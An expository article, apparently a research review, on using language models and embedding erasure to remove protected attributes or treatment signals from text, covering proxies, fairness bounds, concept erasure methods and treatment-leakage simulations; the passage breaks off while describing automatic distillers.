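# Removing a Protected Attribute from Text with Language Models: Methods, Leakage and Limits for Fairness

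## What it means to remove an attribute from text

Text distillation means editing or rewriting a text so that nobody can infer one chosen variable from it, while keeping the rest of the content. This variable, called the forbidden variable, may be a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as gender or race that should not influence a decision. It may also be something else, such as the sentiment of a product review or whether a country took part in a loan programme. The older method is to delete names and pronouns. Language models can now rewrite a whole document from a plain instruction, so they can also change wording that no list of deletions covers.

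An invented job reference for a nurse shows the difference:

> Maria Keller led the night nurses on our children's ward for six years, and she cut medication errors by a third. Her colleagues describe her as warm and endlessly patient. At weekends she coaches a girls' netball team, and she is a devoted mother of two.

Deleting the name and the pronouns leaves this:

> Led the night nurses on our children's ward for six years, and cut medication errors by a third. Colleagues describe as warm and endlessly patient. At weekends coaches a girls' netball team, and is a devoted mother of two.

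The word "mother" still gives the nurse's gender outright. The netball team makes it likely, and "warm" may tip a reader who holds the usual stereotypes. A language model with instructions to hide the gender and keep everything else might produce:

> The candidate led the night nurses on a hospital ward for six years and cut medication errors by a third. Colleagues describe the candidate as considerate and calm under pressure. At weekends the candidate coaches a youth sports team.

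The rewrite removed those words, but most nurses are women, so a reader who guesses "woman" from the job alone will usually be right. Leakage is information about the forbidden variable that someone can still recover from the processed text. The rewrite also damaged the task signal, which is the information that the legitimate use of the text needs. It dropped the children's ward, which a children's hospital would have wanted to know about, and added "calm under pressure", which the referee never said.

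### Why people hide a variable

Hiring is the standard example. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) cites the résumé-screening system that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women. Its training data came from years of male-dominated recruitment, and the system learned to mark down terms and experiences more common among female applicants. An employer who removes gender from résumés before screening hopes to prevent the model, or a human recruiter, from disadvantaging women.

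Telling the reader to ignore the attribute, instead of removing it, leaves the information in front of them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way around this in which a model can use a tool to question a fresh copy of itself. When told to disregard race and gender, the models sometimes used the tool to send the copy the same case with both attributes removed.

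Social scientists have another reason to remove an attribute from text, which is to estimate causal effects correctly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, attaches policy conditions to its loans to governments in crisis. Estimating how those policies affect children's health requires adjusting for confounders, the common causes of the policy and the outcome. One confounder is a government's political will. Existing datasets do not record it, but the papers that IMF staff write for the Fund's board describe it at length. The same papers also set out the policies that the government will have to adopt, which are the treatment being studied. A statistical model that uses the papers to measure political will therefore picks up the treatment as well, and this biases the estimate. Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal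 Inference*, point out that using only documents written before the treatment does not solve the problem, since a doctor's note with the words "will give" reveals the treatment as much as one with the word "gave".

### Unawareness and proxies

The simplest idea of fairness behind removing an attribute is fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. That means dropping a column from a spreadsheet or, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains, leaving gender and ethnicity out of a résumé. The nurse's reference without name and pronouns comes close to meeting this standard.

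The weakness of the idea has been known since at least 2011, when *Fairness Through Awareness* included it in a "catalog of evils" as redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with a practically equivalent one. In redlining, for example, banks refuse services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or are people of colour. The neighbourhood is a proxy, a feature that correlates with the attribute but is not the attribute itself.

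Weak proxies can do harm because they add up. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history reveals much more about a person than one such visit. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations on each of *k* independent, normally distributed features. The best possible guess of someone's group is then right with probability Φ(0.1√*k*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to 54% for one feature and 84% for a hundred, and a page of prose has hundreds of features.

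*Bias in Bios* (2019) measured how much information about gender remains in real text under unawareness. The researchers took online biographies and deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs". They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that guessing at random or from occupation alone would be right 50% of the time. One classifier was right for 65.5% of people and another for 68.2%. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother". So many other words correlated with gender to some degree that deleting them all was not feasible.

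Some proxies are words that a list of gendered terms would be unlikely to include. Leininger and colleagues had language models write German résumés from identical profiles, changing only the applicant's name, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Classifiers could still tell the résumés written for women's names from those written for men's. The résumés for women's names used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, more often. Those ChatGPT wrote for men's names tended to use *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had already merged into a single form. Leininger and colleagues also warn against treating recoverable gender as evidence of discriminatory hiring, because it is a precondition for bias and whether bias follows depends on the screening system.

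Other proxies are awkward to remove because they are also qualifications. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used robotics club membership as one of their markers for male applicants in Singapore, but they concede that an employer could reasonably value it as a sign of technical interest. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), the US Federal Reserve counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group, which would exclude such a feature. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses a broader definition that covers every feature correlated with the attribute, so a rewriter following it will delete robotics clubs.

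### Where the term comes from

The phrase "text distillation" comes from the social-science problem. In *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) defined it as a preprocessing step that removes the treatment-related signal from a document before analysis. They supported it with a simulation in which perfect removal brought the estimated effect much closer to the true one. They suggested that human annotators or machine-learning models could do the removal, but left the choice open.

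Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, used language models to try to remove an attribute from text, a task they renamed disentanglement. They found that neither GPT-4, then a leading model, nor human editors could fully remove sentiment from product reviews. The 2026 paper on the IMF returned to the older name for the same operation.

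Neither is related to knowledge distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a large one. The meanings are easy to confuse because they appear in the same work. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) is about removing personal attributes from text, but the "distillation" in its title is knowledge distillation. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues checked their rewritten reviews using DistilBERT, a small model named after knowledge distillation.

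### The two conditions

Let *W* be the original text, *Z* the forbidden variable and *d* the function that turns the original into the processed text. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues require that

*d*(*W*) ⊥ *Z*,

where ⊥ stands for statistical independence. Processed texts must have the same distribution whatever the value of *Z*. If they do, no reader, human or machine, can guess *Z* from the text any better than from the sizes of the groups. The same then holds for anything computed from the text alone, such as a screening score.

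Independence is a stricter requirement than fooling a model that guesses the attribute. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately bad editor that swapped the sex cues in medical case descriptions, writing "he" for "she" and "husband" for "wife". The swap misled a language model about the patient's sex in 74% of cases, which looks like excellent privacy on some scores. But the edited text still contained all the information about sex. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

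An empty text is trivially independent of the protected attribute, so the definition must also require that the other content be preserved. This condition is harder to define. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues call it minimal intrusiveness and test it by checking whether a classifier can still predict something else from the text, in their case the type of product under review. They suggest similarity of meaning or the number of edited characters as alternative measures, and leave the formal definition to later work.

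The 2026 paper states both conditions for the causal setting, with *T* for the treatment and *U* for the confounder. A perfect distillation keeps all the information the text had about *U*, and is independent of *T* given *U*. In a fairness setting, *T* could be gender and *U* occupation. If the text had to be independent of gender without conditioning on occupation, the rewriter would have to hide that Maria Keller is a nurse, since being a nurse is itself evidence that she is a woman. With the conditional version, the rewriter can keep "nurse" and has to remove only further clues to her gender. *TaCo* (2023) reports that occupation alone predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy in the biographies collected by *Bias in Bios*. If a classifier does worse than that on gender, the text can no longer identify everyone's occupation correctly.

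Distillation can fail in two basic ways. Under-distillation leaves traces of the forbidden variable, and in the extreme case the text doesn't change at all. Over-distillation removes task signal along with the traces, until in the extreme case no text is left. Daoud and colleagues add that a distiller can fail both ways at once, as the rewritten reference does when it keeps the mention of nursing but drops the mention of children.

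Avoiding both depends on separability, the assumption that the passages carrying the forbidden variable do not overlap with those carrying the task signal. The 2022 paper writes this as *W*<sub>U</sub> ∩ *W*<sub>T</sub> = ∅. Where it holds, removing the attribute only requires finding the passages that carry it and cutting them. In the reference, "Maria Keller" and "she" satisfy the assumption, but "warm and endlessly patient" does not, because it describes how the nurse treats sick children and also fits a stereotype of women. Daoud and colleagues considered separability plausible for many documents, but noted that it fails when, for example, a treatment affects the tone of the whole text.

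### Ways of changing the text

Four kinds of intervention are in use, and they differ in what they require and in whether a person can check the result by reading it.

| Intervention | What it needs | Readable result? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words or passages | A word list, human coders, or a classifier trained on labelled documents | Yes, with gaps |
| Rewriting by a prompted model | An instruction, usually with a few examples, and permission to send the text to the model | Yes |
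| Rewriting by a trained model | Many example rewrites and a model that one can train further | Yes |
| Changing the embedding | Usually many labelled documents, plus access to the embeddings and to the system that uses them | No |

Deletion can be done crudely with a list of pronouns, or carefully by a team of coders with a codebook. Automatic versions score each passage by how well it predicts the forbidden variable and delete the highest-scoring passages first. This also assumes that the most predictive passages are the ones the variable caused. Daoud and colleagues describe how, if a document contains no direct trace of the treatment, the tool still finds passages that correlate with it through the confounder, and deletes what the analyst wanted to keep. A résumé tool of this design, applied to texts that never mention gender, would start by deleting occupations.

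Prompting a model to remove an attribute requires no labelled dataset. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues told a model to make a review completely neutral while keeping all other information, and gave it three worked examples. In a two-step variant, the model first listed the passages that carried sentiment, then rewrote the review without them. One angry customer complained that a security program slowed the computer down. GPT-4 changed this to "changes in my computer's performance", which hides the complaint but also loses the fact that the computer slowed down. It kept the customer's plan to return the product, so readers can still infer that the review was negative.

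Removing an attribute from text can change what the text means. In the training data of *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers*, the sentence "Schools today champion skill over stereotype!" hints at the writer's occupation. The first rewrite changes "Schools" to "Institutions", and the next changes it to "Organizations". That hides the occupation, but the score for preserved meaning falls from 10 to 8 because the claim is now about organisations in general.

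An advantage of all these edits is that a researcher or an applicant can read the new text and object to it. Reading is not a complete check, however, because even a careful reader of the German résumés would have had no reason to question the word *Fachkraft*.

The remaining approach leaves the words unchanged and alters the embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a text. Iterative nullspace projection, a widely used method, trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute and takes the direction *v* (scaled to length 1) along which the classifier separates the groups. It then replaces every embedding *x* with *x* − (*v*·*x*)*v*, which removes the component along *v*, and repeats the procedure with a new classifier. This method also assumes separability, in the sense that the protected attribute and the task signal occupy different directions in the embedding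 space. If they don't, each further round removes some of the task signal.

Erasing a protected attribute from embeddings is often hampered by a lack of labels, because privacy law and gaps in data collection keep many organisations from knowing their users' protected attributes. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tries to erase the signal from user profiles without those labels. An embedding is also a list of numbers, which a human recruiter or a commercial chatbot that accepts only text cannot use. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues add that when people cannot separate the attribute from the content in words, an altered embedding may not correspond to any text a person could write.

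## What theory says about the cost of removal

Removing an attribute completely guarantees demographic parity, which means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. If the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than another, complete removal also makes some mistakes unavoidable, and their minimum number can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The guarantee

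Take any rule that reads only the processed text *d*(*W*), and let *S* be the set of texts it accepts. If *d*(*W*) ⊥ *Z*, then

P(accept | *Z* = 0) = P(*d*(*W*) ∈ *S* | *Z* = 0)
= P(*d*(*W*) ∈ *S* | *Z* = 1) = P(accept | *Z* = 1).

The middle step is the definition of independence, and the other two restate what accepting means. The proof works for a keyword filter, a language model or a human recruiter, and for rules nobody has written yet. This is the main advantage of cleaning the text instead of auditing every system that uses it. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) makes the same argument for embeddings.

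The guarantee fails if the rule uses anything else related to the attribute, such as a photograph or a lower pass mark for one group. Parity also doesn't require independence. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that a decision rule with a fixed threshold only needs to accept both groups at equal rates, which it can do even when their texts look different.

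### The cost when groups differ

Suppose groups A and B have the same number of applicants, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. Any rule that uses only attribute-free text accepts the same share *p* of both groups. If it accepts 50% of group A, it must reject qualified applicants who make up at least 10% of that group. In general, the error rate is at least |0.60 − *p*| for group A and at least |*p* − 0.40| for group B. These add up to at least 0.20 for any *p*, so the average error rate is at least 10%.

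| Share accepted in both groups | Minimum error in A | Minimum error in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.40 |

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a decision rule satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more. This bound holds for every transformation of the data and every decision rule that satisfies demographic parity, so a better model cannot lower it.

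The overall error rate can hide this loss of accuracy, because it weights each group by its size, while the bound weights both groups equally. If group B made up only 5% of applicants, a rule that accepted 60% of everyone could misjudge 20% of group B and still have an overall error rate of 1%.

In the example with equal groups, an average error of 10% is the best case, and ordinary rewriting may do much worse. Suppose being qualified means holding a licence, and nothing else in the text indicates who is qualified. The licence is a clue to the group, since more members of A have one. Deleting it from every text removes the clue but leaves the employer guessing who is qualified, with an average error of 50%. To reach 10%, the rewriter could delete the licence from the texts of a third of the licence holders in group A and none in group B. It would then treat people with the same qualification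 differently because of their group. Parikh and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where making two groups' data look alike can require treating similar patients differently.

The bound is a minimum on total errors, and most rules already make more errors than that, so moving toward parity can add few errors at first. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. With no attempt at fairness, the error rates for men and women summed to 0.275, and the rates of positive predictions differed by 0.189. They then trained the network against an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from the first one's internal representation. At a moderate setting, the difference fell to 0.032 and the summed error rate rose only to 0.295. At the strongest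 setting, the summed error rate rose to 0.360, but the difference fell only to 0.028.

### What partial removal guarantees

Real rewriting leaves some leakage, and the accuracy of an attribute classifier shows how much unfairness that leakage allows. Suppose a text collection has equally many men and women, and a classifier guesses the writer's gender with accuracy *a*. Let *r* be the share of women it labels "woman" and *s* the share of men it labels "woman". Its accuracy is the average of its success rates on women and men:

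*a* = ½[*r* + (1 − *s*)], so *r* − *s* = 2*a* − 1.

If a decision rule accepts everyone the classifier labels "woman", the acceptance rates of women and men differ by exactly 2*a* − 1. For the better classifier in *Bias in Bios*, whose accuracy *a* is 68.2%, the difference is 36 percentage points.

Any rule whose acceptance rates for men and women differ by *g* can serve as a gender classifier with accuracy (1 + *g*)/2. If the best possible classifier has accuracy *a*\*, no rule can have a gap larger than 2*a*\* − 1. If that accuracy is 55%, the gap can be at most 10 percentage points. Zhao and Gordon state this limit in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts.

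The limit depends on the best possible classifier, and nobody can be sure they have trained it. Low accuracy from a trained classifier therefore doesn't rule out a large gap, although high accuracy does prove that one is possible. The worst-case gap also doesn't predict what an actual employer's rule will do, since few employers select for the words that reveal gender.

When the groups differ in size, the formula must use the average of the success rates in the two groups instead of plain accuracy. If 90% of the nurses in a collection are women, a classifier that always predicts "woman" is right 90% of the time, but as a decision rule it accepts everyone, so there is no gap between the acceptance rates of women and men.

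Partial removal also lowers the minimum error. In the example of groups A and B, the error rates must sum to at least 0.20 − (2*a*\* − 1), where *a*\* is the best classifier's accuracy at guessing the group from the text. If that accuracy is 55%, the average error is at least 5%, compared with 10% under complete removal. An employer who wants no mistakes has to accept a text from which the group can be guessed with at least 60% accuracy, because guessing "A" for every qualified applicant and "B" for everyone else is right 60% of the time.

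### Removing only what the outcome does not explain

One way to avoid the forced errors is to let the text reveal the group to the extent that the true outcome does, and remove every other clue. In symbols,

*d*(*W*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*,

where *Y* is the true outcome. Parikh and colleagues call this class-conditional invariance, as opposed to marginal invariance, which removes all trace of the attribute. The texts of qualified applicants must have the same distribution in both groups, and so must the texts of unqualified applicants. The licence can stay.

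Applying the two-line proof separately to qualified and unqualified people shows that every rule on such text satisfies equalized odds. This is the condition that error rates are the same across groups among people with the same true outcome. Suppose a rule accepts a share *t* of the qualified and a share *f* of the unqualified. A group in which a share π is qualified then has an acceptance rate of π*t* + (1 − π)*f*, and the rates for A and B differ by

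(0.60 − 0.40)(*t* − *f*).

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the rule accepts 62% of group A and 48% of group B. A rule that makes no mistakes accepts 60% and 40%. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that the minimum error disappears under this kind of removal, and that the gap in acceptance rates never exceeds the difference in base rates. In the formula, the gap is zero only if *t* = *f*, when the rule accepts unqualified people as readily as qualified ones, so a useful rule cannot satisfy both fairness conditions here.

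Parikh and colleagues measured how much both versions reduced performance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They first removed half of the positive cases from one group to make the base rates differ more. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the tabular datasets, removing all trace of the attribute lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19, while the conditional version lowered it by at most 0.03. On the X-ray tasks, both versions lowered AUC by only 0.01, but a classifier could still partly recover the patient's sex.

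The conflict is clearest on the Dutch dataset. Marginal removal cut the gap in acceptance rates from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. Conditional removal left the acceptance gap at 0.27 and lowered the error gap to 0.03. But on three of the seven tasks, marginal removal made error rates more equal, because the untreated model had used the attribute more than the outcome justified.

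The conditional version is also more stable. If the share of qualified people in one group changes, but qualified and unqualified people write as before, the texts remain independent of the group given the outcome. Marginal independence no longer holds, because the two groups' texts now mix the two kinds in different proportions. Parikh and colleagues trained models on groups with equal base rates, then tested them on groups whose base rates increasingly differed. The marginal version's acceptance gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the conditional version's error gap went from 0.05 to 0.03. A rewriter that achieves parity for this year's applicants may therefore fail to achieve it for next year's.

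Conditional removal also has drawbacks. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, 87% of the people accepted from group A are qualified, compared with 75% from group B, so acceptance is stronger evidence of qualification in group A. Conditional removal can also hide useful differences among people with the same outcome. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group of patients. Making the sick patients in both groups look alike hides how sick they are.

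Equalized odds can also reduce accuracy, even though it permits perfect prediction. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studied cases in which the other data contain no information about the attribute beyond what the outcome explains, and both groups contain people with every outcome. In these cases, a rule that satisfies equalized odds can do no better than the best rule that ignores the attribute, so any improvement from knowing the attribute is lost. Xu also proved that, when rules may use randomness, each further reduction in unfairness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

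The hardest requirement in practice is a trustworthy record of the true outcome. Zhao and colleagues' method uses outcome labels in training, and labels such as past performance ratings may reflect the prejudice that the employer wants to remove. Suppose that 60% of each group is qualified, but earlier managers marked a third of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. The recorded rates would then be 60% and 40%, as in the example, and conditional removal would preserve this false difference. A rule that accepted only the 60% of each group who are qualified would make no mistakes, but judged by these records, it would appear to be wrong about 20% of group B. Its measured average error would be 10%, the theoretical minimum.

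### How much can survive perfect erasure

The bounds so far concern one decision. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of an embedding can survive when nobody yet knows what it will be used for. The analysis assumes a finite number of possible embeddings, more of them than there are groups. It also assumes that each possible embedding occurs in only one group, so that the originals give the attribute away entirely. Under these conditions complete erasure is always possible, but the result can carry at most

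H(*X* | *Z*)

bits of information about the original embedding *X*. This quantity is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once one knows the group *Z*. With two equally large groups it is one bit less than the information in the original, and that bit is the attribute itself. Every bit kept above this ceiling leaks at least one bit about the attribute.

An eraser can reach the ceiling only if both groups' embeddings have the same list of probabilities, though the embeddings themselves may differ. It then pairs each embedding from one group with an equally probable one from the other and gives both the same output. If the lists differ, exact pairing is impossible, so the paper's method assigns some outputs at random, which loses further information.

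The ceiling counts all information equally, so it can be a poor guide to how much of the task signal survives. Suppose the texts of groups A and B reveal only the group and whether the person has a licence, which 60% of group A and 40% of group B do. Both groups then have the same two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, and the eraser that reaches the ceiling pairs licensed people in A with unlicensed people in B. It keeps 0.97 bits, but an employer who wants licensed workers and accepts everyone with the more common output will be right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B. Deleting the licence from the texts of a third of A's licence holders keeps only 0.70 bits but allows an average error of 10%.

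In the paper's simulations, the method reached the ceiling when the groups' distributions matched. The researchers also used it to remove religion from embeddings of online comments, where it left less leakage than earlier methods and kept about as much other information as the nonlinear ones. The theoretical guarantee did not strictly apply to the comments, because the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from a limited sample.

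### Methods that try to keep the task signal

Recent methods for embeddings are designed to remove no more information than necessary. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to encode an embedding and a second to reconstruct the original from the code and the attribute label. Because the second network receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain the attribute, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the two. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the method has removed only the attribute.

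The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues note that if it isn't, some of the content reveals the attribute, and no method can hide the attribute while keeping all of the content. This is the same problem as a failure of separability in text. They tested the method on the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. At a setting where a classifier guessed gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, another classifier could still identify the right profession out of 28 for about 74% of people. With Obliviator, the best competing method, the figure was 61%.

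Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, designed Obliviator to remove the attribute in small steps so that they could measure the loss after each one. The loss depended heavily on which language model had produced the embeddings. With embeddings from DeepSeek, a more capable model than the older BERT, and with profession labels to guide the erasure, they removed gender almost completely while profession accuracy fell only slightly. They suggest that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between the attribute and the task.

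That can explain only part of the loss. A better model may store gender and profession more separately, but it cannot change how many nurses are women. Parikh and colleagues note that a similar error bound applies to tasks with many outcomes, if one treats each profession as a yes-or-no question.

In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues removed race from embeddings of tweets while varying how closely dialect and sentiment were related. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The more skewed the sample, the more sentiment information the erasure destroyed. They attribute this to biased estimates of the statistical dependence, but Zhao and Gordon's bound predicts a loss even with perfect estimates. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the share of happy tweets in this sample differs by 60 points between dialects, and full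 removal forces an average error of at least 30% in predicting sentiment on tweets with the same mix.

Linear erasure only prevents linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed a linear erasure method called SPLICE, which removes the directions in an embedding that correlate with the attribute while preserving the embedding's covariance with the task label. They proved that preserving this covariance makes no difference if a new linear classifier is then trained without regularization (a penalty on large weights), because its predictions will be the same as after any other linear method that removes the same directions.

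The extra care can help when nobody retrains the model. Holsteg and colleagues applied SPLICE to Llama 2 to stop it from choosing "he" or "she" by stereotype (as with "plumber") while letting it still use factual gender (as with "waitress"). Before the change, a one-unit increase in how stereotypically male a profession was multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. SPLICE reduced this factor to 0.79, where 1 means no influence. The factor for factual gender rose from 15.71 to 24.27, whereas an earlier linear method lowered it to 12.14. Like other linear methods, SPLICE still depends on separability.

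In *MANCE*, Avitan (2026) tries to protect content correlated with the protected attribute by keeping each change within the region where embeddings of natural inputs lie. Avitan reports that this does less damage, for the same amount of leakage, than allowing changes in any direction.

### From embeddings to readable text

The parity guarantee, the error bound and the 2*a* − 1 relation all apply to readable text, because their proofs use nothing specific to embeddings. The ceiling on perfect erasure also applies when its assumptions hold. The analysis requires a finite number of possible texts, which a length limit ensures. It also assumes that each text belongs to only one group, but many texts could describe either a man or a woman.

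The method for reaching the ceiling is of little use for text, because it would replace one person's reference with an output shared by an unrelated person in the other group, and the result might read well but be false. A rewriter restricted to true statements can omit a licence that someone holds but cannot add one that they lack. It therefore has fewer options than an embedding method, and its smallest achievable error is the same or higher. It also has to keep some facts. For example, a prosecutor has to know the charged offence, so if offences differ by race, the text will still carry some information about race.

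Guarantees against linear classifiers do not apply to rewritten text, since neither people nor language models read linearly. The percentages from the embedding experiments describe altered embeddings, so they do not apply either. Conditional removal is also harder to enforce by prompting. An embedding method can use outcome labels to penalise leftover clues during training, whereas someone writing a prompt can only ask the model to keep whatever bears on the applicant's ability to do the job, and none of these theorems shows how well the model will comply.

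## Simulations in which the true answer is known

The theorems give the smallest loss that removal can cause, but not the loss a practical tool causes. Measuring that loss requires knowing the right answer, which is rarely possible with real documents. Social scientists therefore generate artificial documents about cases in which they have set the effect of a treatment. They distil the documents, estimate the effect, and measure how far the estimate is from the effect they set.

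### Treatment leakage

Political will in the IMF study is one of many confounders that researchers try to measure through text because no dataset records them. *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology* (Schwitter, Bach and Klamm, 2026) gives political ideology and emotional states as other examples.

This works only if the text doesn't also depend on the treatment. Treatment leakage means that the text *W* carries information about the treatment *T* even among cases with the same value of the confounder *U*.

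The doctor's note described by Daoud and colleagues leaks in this way. The researcher needs to know the patient's condition, but the note that describes it also reveals the treatment, whether the doctor writes "will give" or "gave".

Product titles can leak too. *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (Feng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "clearance", which a shop might add to a title after deciding on a discount.

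### How leakage biases an estimate

Daoud and colleagues estimate effects by inverse propensity weighting. A case's propensity π is its probability of receiving the treatment, given its confounders. Each treated case gets the weight 1/π and each untreated case 1/(1 − π), so a case counts for more when its treatment status was less likely given its confounders.

Suppose a doctor has 100 seriously ill and 100 mildly ill patients, and gives a drug to 80 of the seriously ill and 20 of the mildly ill. Without the drug, the seriously ill would score 50 on a health test and the mildly ill 60. The drug adds 5 points to the score of anyone who takes it. The treated patients then average 57 and the untreated patients 58, so the drug appears to do slight harm.

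Weighting corrects this by counting each of the 80 seriously ill patients on the drug 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each of the 20 mildly ill ones 1/0.2 = 5 times, so that each group counts as 100 patients. It balances the patients without the drug in the same way. The weighted averages are 60 and 55, and their difference is the true effect of 5.

Now suppose the researcher has no record of who was seriously ill, and predicts the propensities from the doctor's journals. If the journals mention the drug, a model can predict perfectly who received it, giving those patients a propensity of 1 and everyone else 0. All the weights then equal 1, so they don't adjust for illness even though the journals describe it accurately, and the estimated effect is −1 again.

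Imperfect leakage can also cause this problem. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) proved in *The Confounder Trap* that if the best possible classifier gets the treatment wrong for a share *R* of documents, at most *R*/α of the documents can have propensities between α and 1 − α. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of documents have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. This leaves few documents whose treatment could have gone either way, and the estimate depends on comparing such documents.

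Weaker leakage can also bias the estimate by making unlike cases look alike. Suppose a patient's journal contains alarming words when the patient is very ill or when the drug has side effects. If a patient on the drug and a patient not on it have equally alarming journals, the one on the drug is probably less ill, since side effects account for some of the words. Comparing patients with similar journals then makes the drug look better than it is. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias.

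### A perfect distiller

The 2022 simulation by Daoud and colleagues shows how large the errors can be. They simulated 10,000 cases in which the treatment was an IMF programme and the hidden confounder was the country's political situation with respect to the IMF. They set the programme's true effect on the outcome to 5, and used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to generate a 20-paragraph document for each case.

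Each paragraph had a 20% chance of being about the treatment, a 20% chance of being about the confounder, and a 60% chance of being general background. The researchers started each paragraph with a suitable prompt, such as a sentence about the IMF mandating labour-market deregulation. For each treatment or confounder topic, they also multiplied GPT-2's probabilities for eight keywords, relative to other words, by about 55. Only about 1% of documents (0.8<sup>20</sup>) would contain no paragraph about the treatment, so nearly every document revealed the treatment.

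The researchers knew the topic of every paragraph, so they could delete exactly the ones about the treatment. They compared the estimate from this perfect distillation with five others, all of which also accounted for three recorded variables.

| Information about the hidden confounder | Estimated effect (true value 5) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its true value | 5.5 | 3.4 to 7.6 |
| None | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.1 |
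| Undistilled text | −7.0 | −9.4 to −4.6 |
| Text without treatment or confounder paragraphs | −2.9 | −5.1 to −0.6 |
| Text without treatment paragraphs | 3.5 | 1.2 to 5.8 |
| True propensities | 4.9 | 2.2 to 7.6 |

Using the undistilled text produced more error than using no text. The estimated propensities clustered near 0 and 1, so the result resembled an unweighted comparison, as in the doctor's example. An unweighted comparison ignores the recorded variables as well as the hidden one, which would explain the larger error. Daoud and colleagues advise that leaving out a leaking text may be better than using it undistilled.

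Over-distillation returned the estimate to roughly its value without any text. Under-distillation and over-distillation both reversed the sign of the effect, with intervals that excluded zero, so a researcher would have confidently reported that a helpful programme did harm.

Perfect removal reduced the error from 12 points to 1.5, but it relied on a record of each paragraph's topic, which nobody has for real documents. The simulation also kept treatment and confounder in separate paragraphs, so deleting one never damaged the other. The remaining error may come partly from chance and partly from the model that estimated the propensities, since using the true propensities gave an error of 4.9 points.

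### Four automatic distillers

In their later paper, Daoud and colleagues replaced the perfect distiller with four methods that a researcher could use on real documents. Each has a stringency setting that controls how much it removes.

Similarity-based passage removal requires examples of text about the treatment, such as descriptions of IMF policies. It compares each passage's word counts with those of the examples using cosine similarity, which is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. It then deletes every passage whose similarity is above a chosen threshold.

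Distant supervision needs only a record of which documents belong to treated cases, not examples. Because this record labels whole documents and the distiller has to choose passages, the researchers train a classifier to predict treatment from documents, then apply it to single passages. They use the passages with probabilities closest to 0 or 1 as examples of a strong treatment signal, and a sample of the others as examples of a weak one. They then train a second classifier to distinguish the two kinds, and the distiller deletes passages that this classifier scores above a threshold.

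Salient feature removal changes a numerical summary of the document instead of its passages. The researchers used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and describes each document by its mix of them. They ranked the topics by how strongly each was associated with the treatment and removed the top few.

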